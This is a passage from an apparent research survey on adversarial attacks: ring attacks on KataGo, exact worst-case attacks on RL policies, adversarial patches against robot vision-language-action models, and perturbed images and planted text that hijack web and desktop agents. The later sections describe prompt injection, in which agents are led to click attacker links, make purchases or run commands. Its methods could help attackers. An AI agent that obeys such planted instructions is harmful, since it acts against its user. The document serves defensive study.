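These rates count a game as a success if any one of its altered positions fools the program, and an average game has about 600,000 of them. Against KataGo's policy, the attack evaluated an average of 128,000 positions per game. Most meaningless stones are therefore harmless, much as most random noise is harmless to an image classifier.

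Search made the attack harder only above a certain amount. The table shows the attack's success against KataGo on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program, had played against itself.

| Simulations per move | Wrong value, one stone | Wrong value, up to two stones | Losing move, one stone | Losing move, up to two stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| 10 | 89% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
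| 25 | 84% | 89% | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 53% | 58% | 21% | 68% |

With 19 games, each game accounts for about five percentage points, so the small differences mean little. The drop at 50 simulations is clearer. Serious play uses far more search than that, and these results do not show that the attack would work against thousands of simulations. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, also finds that search hides some failures in AlphaZero-style networks.

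Lopsided games were harder to attack. The one-stone attack on the policy failed in all 20 games that KataGo had played against a much weaker version of itself, limited to five simulations. The winner of such a game is obvious, so the position is far from where the judgement would change, like an image far from a classifier's decision boundary.

Three amateur players checked 100 of the successful examples. They quickly confirmed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them, and agreed about the rest after longer thought and discussion. In a separate check of the program's moves, they recognised all of the mistakes made without search but only 70% of those made with it, because a program that looks ahead tends to avoid the crudest errors. The players also saw the program's original move, which made mistakes easier to recognise than in a real game.

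NoGo, another board game, has no human experts, so Lan and colleagues used a weak search program as the judge. The attacked network beat this program in all of the 1,000 games between them, but in 10 of 20 games the attack found a mistake by the network that the program could identify.

Many of the errors arose because KataGo's network relied on the order of moves. The network takes the recent moves as input along with the board, and the latest move usually shows where the fight is. A meaningless stone played last shifts the network's policy away from that fight. When Lan and colleagues averaged the policy over two orderings of the same moves, the attack's success rate without search fell from 84% to 58% with one meaningless stone and from 100% to 89% with two.

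This dependence is also a weakness of the experiment. In the two-stone attack, the altered history implies that KataGo chose a pointless move one turn earlier. Wang, Gleave and colleagues call this unrealistic in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). They add that an attacker who can dictate an opponent's moves could just make the opponent resign.

### An opponent that wins with a ring of stones

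Wang and colleagues limited their attacker to acting within the game, as Gleave and colleagues did with their adversarial blocker and wrestlers. During training, the attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its parameters or compute gradients.

The adversary started from a random network and learned from games against a frozen copy of KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because it would have learned little from losing every game to a much stronger opponent, it first faced early, weak versions of KataGo, then later ones, and finally ones that searched.

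The first successful adversary exploited the scoring rules. It left scattered stones inside KataGo's territory, and KataGo, far ahead, passed too early. The adversary then passed too, ending the game. Human players would have removed the scattered stones as dead, but the computer rules left them on the board, where they cancelled KataGo's territory. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after using 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training. Lan and colleagues objected that KataGo would have won under realistic scoring.

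Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could lose it the game. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. They trained a second adversary, using about 14% as much compute as KataGo's training, and it learned to exploit a weakness that does not depend on the scoring rules. The adversary lets KataGo build a large group that closes into a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

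| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the passing fix | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| With the passing fix | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, a move takes more than an hour on good home hardware. The last two rates come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance, but both are clearly lower than the rates at 4,096 visits. More search therefore helps, but it takes longer than most users would accept.

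The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that KataGo has a specific weakness, since a player that was simply stronger would beat the amateurs and professionals too.

An expert player on the team learned the adversary's strategy by studying its games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server, and he won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. A human professional given that head start would almost never lose to anyone.

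### Defences and new attackers

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with a ring attack under way. The original adversary soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the retrained networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks and added two of their own. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. One figure in the table, for the December network at 65,536 visits, comes from the team's summary,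 *Beyond the Board* (2024).

| Defended program | New attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Same ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
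| After nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The May network did worse than the December one at 65,536 visits, but it faced a different attacker, so this is not evidence that KataGo had become weaker. By then, KataGo's developers had added positions from the December attacks to its training.

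In the gift attack, which does not use a ring, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently to take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The network receives an input that marks moves illegal under this rule, and the sacrifice would not help KataGo even without the rule. The gift attack works less well than the ring attacks when KataGo searches more.

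Nine rounds of training gave some protection. The final program usually beat all the earlier adversaries, and the separately trained adversary almost stopped winning at 4,096 visits. But that adversary used less than 5% as much computing as the program it attacked, and it also found a ring. People find the rings similar and equally easy to handle, but the program seems to have learned to handle each kind separately instead of learning what they have in common.

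KataGo's developer suggested that convolutional networks judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails for large rings. The transformer result makes it unlikely that this is the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that trains only against copies of itself may never encounter an attack on a ring. They have not tested a program trained in a very different way, so this remains a guess. They also say that a much deeper transformer might do better, and cite a convolutional-transformer hybrid that was more robust but still vulnerable.

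Defending against one fixed attack took little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think a program might become fully robust if researchers could produce a large and varied enough set of attacks with little computing.

### Go and chess since 2024

KataGo released stronger networks in March and April 2026, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* describes a later transformer network. All the win rates above come from networks dated May 2024 or earlier, so the current ones may be either more or less robust. Tseng and colleagues' attack on a transformer is a reason not to assume that the new design has solved the problem.

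In July 2026 the top-ranked professional, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one. He had a two-stone head start and five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds (信報財經新聞, *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*, 2026). The deciding game was a calm contest over territory, unlike a ring attack. The match suggests that KataGo's lead over the best human is modest under such limits. It also gives a sense of how large the ring weakness is, since the world's best player received two stones, whereas the researcher who used the ring strategy gave KataGo nine.

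*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) attacks chess models that read a game as a list of moves and predict the next one. The attacker plays only legal moves and tries to make the model reply with an illegal one. For each legal move, one version of the attack computes the probability the model would give to its most likely illegal reply, then plays the move for which that probability is highest. For example, if the probability is 3% after a knight move and 20% after a bishop move, it plays the bishop move. The rules of chess determine whether a reply is an error, so the test needs no human judge or stronger chess program.

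### Checking every allowed change

Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so researchers can show that an attack exists but cannot check every position to rule one out. They can check every case in much smaller problems. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*, Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022) trained policies that read short lists of whole numbers. A simulated taxi, for example, reads its position, its fuel level from 0 to 10, and its passenger's location and destination. The attacker can falsify one chosen number by a limited amount at every step.

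For each true state, the method runs the policy on every permitted false reading and records every action the policy could choose. A model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities for such systems, then finds the sequence of false readings most likely to cause a particular bad event.

In a toy example, the state is a number from 0 to 4, and the policy never reaches state 2 without interference. If the attacker can shift the reading by up to 1, the policy may receive 0, 1 or 2 when the true state is 1. The checker tries all three readings and finds that a reading of 2 always leads the system to state 2.

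The table compares this exact worst case with two attacks based on FGSM. Each figure is the increase in the probability of the bad event, in percentage points.

| Falsified number (largest change) | Bad event | Exact worst case | FGSM on that number | FGSM on all numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi: "done" (1) | Drives on forever with a passenger | 44 | 19 | 0 |
| Taxi: "done" (1) | Drives on forever without a passenger | 0 | 0 | 0 |
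| Taxi: fuel (2) | Runs out of fuel with a passenger | 100 | 25 | 0 |
| Stock trading: selling price (1) | Bankruptcy | 81 | 8 | 0 |
| Power grid: non-renewable supply (1) | Blackout within 100 steps | 95 | 39 | 98 |

The gradient attacks often missed most of the danger. In the fuel test, attacking all the numbers with FGSM had no effect, although changing the fuel reading alone could make the taxi run out of fuel every time. In the power-grid test, FGSM on all numbers exceeds the "exact worst case" only because it can change more than one number. The second row reports a proof that false values of "done" within the limit cannot cause that event, which a failed attack could not show.

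A change of only 1 or 2 can make a large difference to what a state means. The taxi's tank holds only ten units, so an error of two is a fifth of its capacity. A perfect driver given the same false fuel reading might also run out of fuel, and the method does not distinguish such cases from mistakes by the policy.

Gross and colleagues also retrained the taxi policy against false values of "done". The FGSM attack on that entry then had no effect, but attacks on each of the other entries succeeded every time. The exact check took about a minute or less in these tasks, but it has to build a model of every state the policy could reach under attack and runs out of memory on large problems.

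### Comparison with pixel attacks

Researchers found the ring attack by optimising an opponent against KataGo, much as pixel attacks are found by optimising an image against a classifier. To their knowledge, nobody had exploited the weakness before, although KataGo had played tens of millions of training games and many professionals had used it for years. Several simple, odd strategies that the researchers wrote by hand did poorly against the version with the passing fix.

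Once the attack has been found, however, people can use it without the optimiser. Go players can learn the ring strategy and adapt it as the game develops, whereas a person cannot look at an image perturbation and draw a working one for another photograph. The adversary trained on KataGo won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs, partly because its search still modelled its opponent as KataGo. People using the same strategy have beaten both, as well as the programs FineArt and Sai, so the weakness is much more widely shared than the adversary's win rates suggest.

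The errors are obvious to people in both settings, but for different reasons. An altered photograph still looks like the original, so its correct label is obvious. A ring game has no original to supply the correct answer, but people can recognize the mistake because even a novice can learn to defend the ring.

In the ring attack, the adversary wins by playing legal stones that all appear correctly in KataGo's input, and the attack does not depend on a small perturbation norm. Lan and colleagues' two-stone attack is closer to a pixel attack because it changes few points on the board and leaves the correct move unchanged, but it needs a false game history. Gross and colleagues' attacker also falsifies the policy's input.

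Useful but fragile features better explain failures on a board. Pixel attacks work by adding up thousands of tiny changes, which cannot explain these failures because the smallest possible change on a board is one stone. A rule for judging groups that works in nearly all self-play games produces a high win rate in training, even if it fails on rings. Wang and colleagues found some support for this explanation in KataGo's network. They compared two positions that differed by one stone, which closed the ring in only one of them. The network's activity was similar until its 26th layer, where a few channels diverged sharply. Training against the ring attack changed the same channels.

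## Robots and computer agents built on vision-language models

A Go program receives the exact board position, but a household robot or an online shopping agent has to work out its situation from camera images or screenshots. Many such agents now use a vision-language model for this. Some use a single network that maps the image directly to an action. Others first turn the image into a written description, which a second model uses to choose an action.

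### Two routes from image to action

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) take the direct route. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, write such a model as:

aₜ = f(xₜ, l)

Here xₜ is the camera image at step t, l is an instruction such as "put the bottle into the pot", and aₜ is the action, often seven numbers that move and turn the gripper and open or close it. The robot performs the action, takes another image and repeats the process. An attacker who knows the model's parameters can attack it much as they would an image classifier, because they can compute gradients from the action back to the pixels.

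On the indirect route, the description may be a caption, a list of the buttons and links on a web page, or a task-level state, which is a short account of the situation such as "the mug is on the table, the sink is empty, the mug still has to be washed". The second model, which reads this description, depends on its accuracy, just as game agents depend on the accuracy of the object lists they read. Many agents also give the second model the image.

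A vision model's text description leaves out most of the detail in an image, so most small changes to the pixels don't alter a single word. But a change that does alter the description can replace a whole fact. Suppose an attacker makes the model write that the mug is in the sink when it isn't. A planner that then sends the gripper to the sink has made the right choice given the description, and a better planner would do the same unless it could check the description against another source.

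A captioning network writes captions from pixels, so an attacker may be able to fool it by changing the pixels. A browser builds its list of page elements from the site's code, so altering a product photo doesn't change the list. But on many sites the seller writes the product's name and description, which appear in the list.

Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, propose a way to measure how far an attack spreads through an agent's components. They represent the agent as a graph and weight each connection by the share of outputs passing along it that would achieve the attacker's goal if everything downstream followed them perfectly. In their example, 80% of captions carry the attacker's goal and the second model follows half of them, so the connection out of the captioner has a weight of 0.8 and the connection out of the second model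 has a weight of 0.4. Comparing the weights separates how often the caption is wrong from how often the second model acts on it.

### A printed patch in front of a robot arm

Wang and colleagues tested the direct route on a real robot arm controlled by OpenVLA, a public vision-language-action model. They printed an 18 cm square patch and mounted it on a rigid stand in the workspace, roughly facing the overhead camera, which kept distortions from the imaging chain fairly mild. They ran each task 50 times with the patch and 50 times without.

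| Task | Success without the patch | Success with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle into a pot | 72% | 12% |
| Move a toy tiger from one bowl to another | 58% | 8% |

These drops are far too large to be due to chance. But an unfamiliar object in view can disturb a robot by itself, and the researchers report no runs with an ordinary printed square in the same place, so the test doesn't show how much of the effect came from the optimised pattern.

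The attacker in this study can use the model's internal information to design the patch but sees only the opening frames of a run. In LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, OpenVLA failed an average of 81.0% of runs with patches designed from the first 30 frames and 58.7% with patches designed from only the first 10. Both figures include runs that would have failed without the patch. Nobody could print and place a patch while the arm was moving, so a real attacker would probably have to watch an earlier run of a similar task.

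A fixed patch stays in the scene, so the robot keeps receiving misleading images while it tries to correct itself. In the simulated runs, the arm left its path, briefly tried to recover and went off course again. An older patch attack, designed from the same frames, caused only short deviations from which the arm usually recovered. Blurring the images or compressing them as JPEGs hardly helped, with failure rates of 80.2% and 79.2%. This fits the earlier finding that large, visible patterns survive such processing better than tiny perturbations.

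### Patches that cause a chosen action

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) set out to do something harder, which was to make a patch that looks like an ordinary picture and causes the arm to do a specific thing, such as stop moving. They also included the control that the printed-patch test lacked. The table shows how often the robot failed its task in the LIBERO simulator, averaged over four groups of tasks. π0-FAST is a second public VLA.

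| Model | No patch | Ordinary patch | Optimised patch, attacker sees only the actions | Optimised patch, attacker knows the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 39.5% | 86.0% | 100% |
| π0-FAST | 14.5% | 20.8% | 100% | 100% |

An ordinary patch raised OpenVLA's failure rate by 16 percentage points in simulation. If such a patch had the same effect on the real arm in the previous test, it would account for roughly a quarter to a third of the drop in success rate, and the optimised pattern would still explain most of the drop. However, the simulated result can't confirm how much an ordinary patch would have affected the real arm.

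Han and colleagues also report results for "physical" patches, which made OpenVLA fail 79.3% of the time when the attacker saw only its actions. They call these patches physical because they designed them using a model trained on recordings of real robots, but they appear to have tested them in the simulator.

The failure rates count any failed task, so even a 100% rate doesn't prove that the arm did what the attacker chose. The researchers separately measure the share of steps that match the attacker's chosen action and report that it was high. They also demonstrated the effect on a real Franka arm putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the printed patch came into view, resumed when they removed it and stopped again when they put it back. This is good evidence that the patch caused the stops, but the demonstration covers one task and the researchers give no success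 rate for it.

An attacker who sees only the actions needs many queries. The default budget was about 205,000 queries per patch, more than most systems in the survey by Grosse and colleagues allow outsiders to make.

### One patch against five robot policies

A patch would be more dangerous if it also worked on robots whose models the attacker had never queried. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, designed a patch against one policy, FastWAM, and tested it unchanged on four others. FastWAM, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy are world action models, whose way of choosing actions incorporates predictions of how the scene will change. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 are VLAs. The patch was 25 cm wide and lay flat beneath an object the robot had to handle. Each entry in the table shows task success over 400 simulated runs.

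| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (used to design the patch) | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 26.0% |

The patch clearly transferred. On the four unfamiliar policies, it did 37 to 56 percentage points more damage than a random patch in the same position. On FastWAM the difference was only about 30 points, because the random patch alone did more than half of the total damage. Without the random patch as a control, FastWAM would have seemed about as vulnerable to the pattern as the others.

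The optimised patch's effect also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On tasks that test whether the robot understands spatial instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 80% of the time with the optimised patch and 88% with the random one. On tasks that vary the object to be picked up, the optimised patch cut Cosmos Policy's success rate from 100% to 7%, while a random patch did not lower it.

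These patches transferred far better than the road-sign patterns that Wang, Xie and colleagues tried on commercial cars. One likely reason is that all five robot policies performed the same simulated tasks and may have learned the same fragile features from similar demonstrations. A simulator also shows every policy the same clean rendering of the patch.

The position of the patch mattered as much as its pattern. When Liu and colleagues moved the same patch to fixed spots on the table, away from the object, the robots' success rate rose to between 51% and 91%, depending on the policy and the spot. In six tasks with two objects, they then put the patch under the second object to make the robots mishandle that one. The robots completed only 7 of 300 runs, but they handled the first object correctly in 90% of the failures. The researchers don't report results for a random patch in this test,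 so some of the failures may come from having any bright square under the second object.

All of these figures come from simulations. Liu and colleagues also printed their patches and report that the patches disrupted a real robot, but they put the measurements in a supplement.

### How a product photo can rewrite a caption

Web agents provide the clearest evidence about the indirect route, because researchers can inspect the description passed from one model to the next. Wu and colleagues used VisualWebArena, which provides working copies of a shop, a forum and a classified-ads site. Their attacker is an ordinary user, such as a seller, who can change only his own product image. He can alter each pixel value by at most 16 brightness steps, and the image covers less than 5% of the screenshot. In each of 200 tasks, the attack counted as successful only if the agent achieved the attacker's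 chosen goal, such as adding his item to the basket.

Some agents use a small, public captioning model to describe each image for the main model, because captions improve ordinary performance. The researchers compared this design with two others, using GPT-4o as the main model.

| Who describes the image | Models used to design the change | Captions carrying the attacker's text | Attacker's goal achieved |
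|---|---|---|---|
| A separate public captioner | The captioner itself | 92% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | Public CLIP models | 38% | 19% |
| Nobody, GPT-4o sees only the screenshot | Public CLIP models | No captions | 10% |

The attacker could compute gradients for the public captioner but had to rely on transfer from other models to attack GPT-4o, so the gap between 92% and 38% does not show that GPT-4o is inherently the more robust captioner. The difference in access still matters in practice, because adding a public captioner to a closed model gives the attacker a component to download and study, and the closed model then acts on that component's captions.

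The second model filtered out many of the false captions. With the public captioner, the attacker reached his goal about a third as often as his text appeared in a caption. Counting false captions therefore overstates the damage to the whole system, but the final result alone doesn't show how thoroughly the captions were corrupted.

Without captions, the altered photo could influence GPT-4o only as a small part of a large screenshot. In a separate, artificial test, the attack succeeded 29% of the time when the image was one-sixteenth the size of the page, and 55% when it was half the size. Adding text that correctly described the original image cut these rates to 13% and 38%. A second, accurate source of information therefore helps, even when the agent doesn't explicitly compare the two.

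### Checking the description with another component

One possible defense is to add a component that reviews the agent's work. Wu and colleagues tested an evaluator, which reads the whole run and can order a second attempt, and a value function, which scores possible actions before the agent takes one. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded when these components received clean captions and when they received the same false captions as the main model.

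| Added component | Nothing added | Component reads clean captions | Component reads false captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 31% | 25% | 36% |
| Value function | 31% | 26% | 38% |

With 200 tasks, differences of five to seven points could be chance, but both components show the same pattern. The pattern is also plausible, because a reviewer that relies on the same false description will tend to approve actions based on it and may reject correct ones. The driving planners' collision scores had a similar weakness.

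Telling GPT-4o to trust the image over the text when the two disagreed did not reduce the attack's success. Wu and colleagues also tested a stricter check, in which GPT-4o captioned each image on the page separately and replaced any text that conflicted with its own caption. This brought the success rate of the attack on the public captioner close to zero. However, an attacker who switches to the CLIP-based method can corrupt 38% of GPT-4o's captions, so the researchers give 38% as an upper bound on the attack's success against this defence. The check also requires many captions, since 70% of the pages they tested had more than ten images.

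These rates may not hold for the agents of late 2026, which could write fewer false captions or act on fewer of them. But Zhang and colleagues' attacks on newer commercial assistants suggest that false descriptions remain a problem.

### From the model's answer to the browser's click

A web agent doesn't execute everything that its model writes. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, divide the process into four stages:

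1. The agent takes a screenshot and lists the elements it could act on, each with a label.
2. The model reads both and writes a reply, often with an explanation.
3. Ordinary software extracts a short command from the reply, such as "click 21", and discards the rest.
4. The browser clicks whichever element currently has the label 21.

The labels can change every time the page loads, so an attack that always makes the model answer "21" may lead the agent to click the attacker's product on one visit and someone else's on the next. Han and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the browser clicked the attacker's item. They used 2,250 tasks in which the agent had chosen a different item without an attack, so every success changed the agent's choice.

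Their attack, WebMirage, alters a single product or profile image by at most 16/255 per pixel value. They optimised each image over many page arrangements, with different neighbours and positions, much as expectation over transformation averages over camera views. WebMirage succeeded 91.9% of the time on average, compared with 17.4% for the best earlier method. Wu and colleagues' attack, which targets the intermediate text, succeeded 8.9% to 15.6% of the time. These figures come from page arrangements the researchers had used to design WebMirage. On new arrangements of the public websites, its success rate fell by only 2 to 8 percentage points, while those of the earlier image attacks mostly fell below 10%.

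On the public websites, the agents had no separate captioner and the list of elements was accurate, yet WebMirage still succeeded in 85% to 90% of tasks. An accurate list offers little protection if the model also looks at the picture when it chooses. The researchers swapped in the adversarial images inside their own browser, so no real site displayed them. For one agent, they followed the tasks to the end, and 86.9% of runs finished with the purchase, booking or selection that the attacker wanted. That was only three percentage points below the share of runs in which the agent clicked the attacker's item.

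The attacker in this study knows the agent's code and its model's parameters, and the models tested are older public ones such as LLaVA and Qwen2-VL. Images designed on one model worked on closely related models 81% to 94% of the time, but on models from other families only 4.5% to 23.8%. The 91.9% is therefore a worst case for someone who runs a public model, and is weak evidence of how vulnerable a closed model would be.

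One defence gave each element a new random label at every step. This cut the attack's success on shopping tasks from 93.8% to 11.7%, but it also cut the agent's accuracy without an attack from 100% to 15.9%, so the defended agent could hardly use the page.

### Losses on the way to a changed computer

Attacks lose more of their effect when the unwanted action is further from what the agent was going to do anyway. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, tested agents that control a whole desktop computer. A visible image on a web page was meant to make the agent run an unwanted command, such as one that deletes a folder. The researchers used their own pages and isolated virtual machines, and they designed each image with full knowledge of the model it would be used against. Over 600 cases and five public models, they measured success at three points:

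| Point in the process | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The model wrote the attacker's text | 84.5% |
| The agent's software accepted it as the intended action | 47.0% |
| The computer changed as the attacker wanted | 20.3% |

The results varied widely between models. UI-TARS-1.5-7B wrote the attacker's text in every case, but the computer never changed as the attacker intended. With Qwen3.5-4B, the attack succeeded fully in 55.8% of cases. The software around a model can therefore stop an attack even when the model has been completely fooled. Here, though, that happened mostly by accident, because commands were badly formatted, clicks landed in the wrong place or the agent returned to its original task.

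The first figure appears to come from saved screenshots, so the drop to 47.0% may partly reflect small changes in how the live page was displayed. The set-up also made the attack easier, because every harmless task already required the agent to open a terminal, the window in which users type commands, so the attack did not have to make the agent open one.

These images were also very sensitive to position. One image produced the attacker's text in 11 of 12 tests at the position it was designed for, but in none of 96 tests at eight nearby positions. WebMirage kept working when its images moved, probably because its optimisation had included such movements. A pattern fitted to a single page layout can be as fragile as one fitted to a single photograph, even though lighting and camera angle don't affect a web page.

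### Instructions that anyone can read

In a separate kind of attack, called prompt injection, an attacker puts readable instructions in a web page to make the agent do something its user didn't request. Someone could do the same to a robot by putting a written sign in front of its camera. Prompt injection differs from an adversarial perturbation because the model may perceive everything correctly, including the words, but mistakenly treat them as a command instead of as part of the page.

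Planted instructions can work even on agents that receive no image of the page. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, tested them on copies of six popular websites. The agents read only the accessibility tree, a structured text list of the page's elements. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link that led to another site. Across six models, attacks succeeded in 25% of 3,780 runs, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

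The researchers also gave agents screenshots, the page's full code, or both, and the attack's success differed very little. Removing images from an agent's input would stop every pixel perturbation in this section but would do little against planted text.

A low attack success rate can also reflect a weak agent. Llama 4 Maverick followed the planted text only 17% of the time, but it completed just 22% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 89% for GPT-5. Korgul and colleagues stopped at the first click, so they did not measure whether an agent would have then done anything harmful on the new site.

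Planted text seems to transfer between models better than pixel changes do. Of the attacks that worked on GPT-5, an average of 82.5% also worked on each of the other models. For attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1, the average was 39.1%. The figures for WebMirage's images on unfamiliar model families were 4.5% to 23.8%, but the comparison is rough because the studies used different models and definitions of success. Still, a difference would make sense, because models interpret ordinary language in much the same way, while a pixel perturbation exploits features that other models may not share.

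An attack on an image can become a text attack when a captioner describes the image to an agent. Wu and colleagues altered a product photo so that the captioner wrote an instruction that nobody looking at the photo would have seen, and GPT-4o read it as text. An attacker who controlled only the image reached their goal in 31% of tasks, compared with 40% when they could put text on the page directly.

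Wu and colleagues found that the captioner attack succeeded 67% of the time with GPT-4V as the main model but only 31% with the newer GPT-4o. They suspect that OpenAI trained GPT-4o to give less weight to instructions from untrusted sources. Such training can defend against instructions from either a seller or a deceived captioner. It cannot help much when the caption contains only false information, such as the wrong colour or price, because the caption then has no instruction for the model to ignore.
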